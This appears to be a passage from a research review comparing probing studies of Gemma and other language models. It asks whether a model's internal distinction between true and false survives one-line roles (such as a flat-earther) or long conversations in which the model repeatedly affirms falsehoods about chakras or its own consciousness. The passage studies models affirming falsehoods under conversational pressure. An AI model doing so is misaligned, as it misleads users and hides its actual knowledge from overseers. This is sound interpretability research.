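Several differences between the studies could explain why the true answer remained readable in some but not in Lampinen and colleagues'. The table lists the main differences and the evidence on each.

| Difference | Where the true answer stayed readable | Where the reading reversed | Evidence on whether it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of context | One opinion, a short description of a character, or up to 32 short exchanges | Conversations of several turns | Length alone is not enough, since long stories had little effect |
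| What the model has said | Little or nothing in support of the falsehood | Many replies that affirm it | Conversations had more effect than stories, but nobody has compared them with one-line pressure using the same probe |
| Type of question | Trivia, science and history | The model's consciousness, chakras | Science answers survived in the same conversations, but they were also off the subject |
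| Model size | 1.5 to 72 billion parameters | 12 and 27 billion, but not 4 billion | The effect grew with size within one family |
| Place of the reading | Before the answer, or at the end of a full statement | At the word "yes" or "no" | Only partly tested |

Model size cannot be the main explanation, because von Klinski and colleagues used a probe to separate true answers from false ones in the same model, Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model one-line roles such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and collected its false answers in each role and its true answers as an ordinary assistant. They then placed both kinds of answer after the role's prompt. The probe ranked true answers above false ones in 90 percent of comparisons, averaged over 15 roles.

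Their results also make it less likely that spiritual subjects are the whole explanation. The probe was right in 99.9 percent of comparisons for a "dogmatic astrologer". It did worst on a wizard from the world of Harry Potter, at 69.3 percent, so even one line can blur the distinction between true and false for some roles. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that a model's knowledge of a richly described fictional world may be entangled with its knowledge of the real one.

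A change of role can change the meaning of a question about the model itself, such as "Do you experience qualia?" If Gemma is speaking as a conscious character, "yes" is the right answer about that character, so role-play is harder to rule out as an explanation. Questions about whether chakras exist do not have this problem, though questions about the model's own powers would.

A model's internal states contain different information at different words, so it matters where they are read. Pandey read them at the last word of the prompt, where the model is about to choose an answer. Lampinen and colleagues read them at the answer word itself, where they may reflect how well that answer fits the conversation. In one experiment, Lampinen and colleagues did intervene before the answer, steering Gemma in a direction that normally makes it say "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering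 made it say "no" more often, so the conversation had changed how the model used its internal states at that point too. After the consciousness conversation, the steering still worked roughly as intended.

Von Klinski and colleagues took their readings at the end of a complete sentence. This may have made true and false sentences easier to tell apart, because the true ones came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character. A sentence that mentions "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus" differs in style from one about a government cover-up, and a probe could pick up on that difference. It could not do so if the answer were only "yes" or "no".

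The best-supported explanation is that a model's internal distinction between true and false changes most when its own turns in a long conversation repeatedly affirm the falsehood. The contrast between conversations and stories supports this, as does the swing between sides in the debate. It would also explain why a user's single mistaken opinion has less effect. But the studies used different probes as well as different conversations, and von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges.

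Researchers could separate the two explanations by running both probes on Gemma 3 27B after the chakras conversation and after a one-line role. If von Klinski and colleagues' probe still picked out the true answers after the conversation, Lampinen and colleagues' probe had probably followed the speaker. If both probes reversed after the conversation but not after the one-line role, the conversation itself would be responsible. Testing for conformity requires a third context, in which seven participants give a wrong answer before the model has spoken. The model would then have seen the falsehood many times without having said it. None of these probe studies has tested this context.
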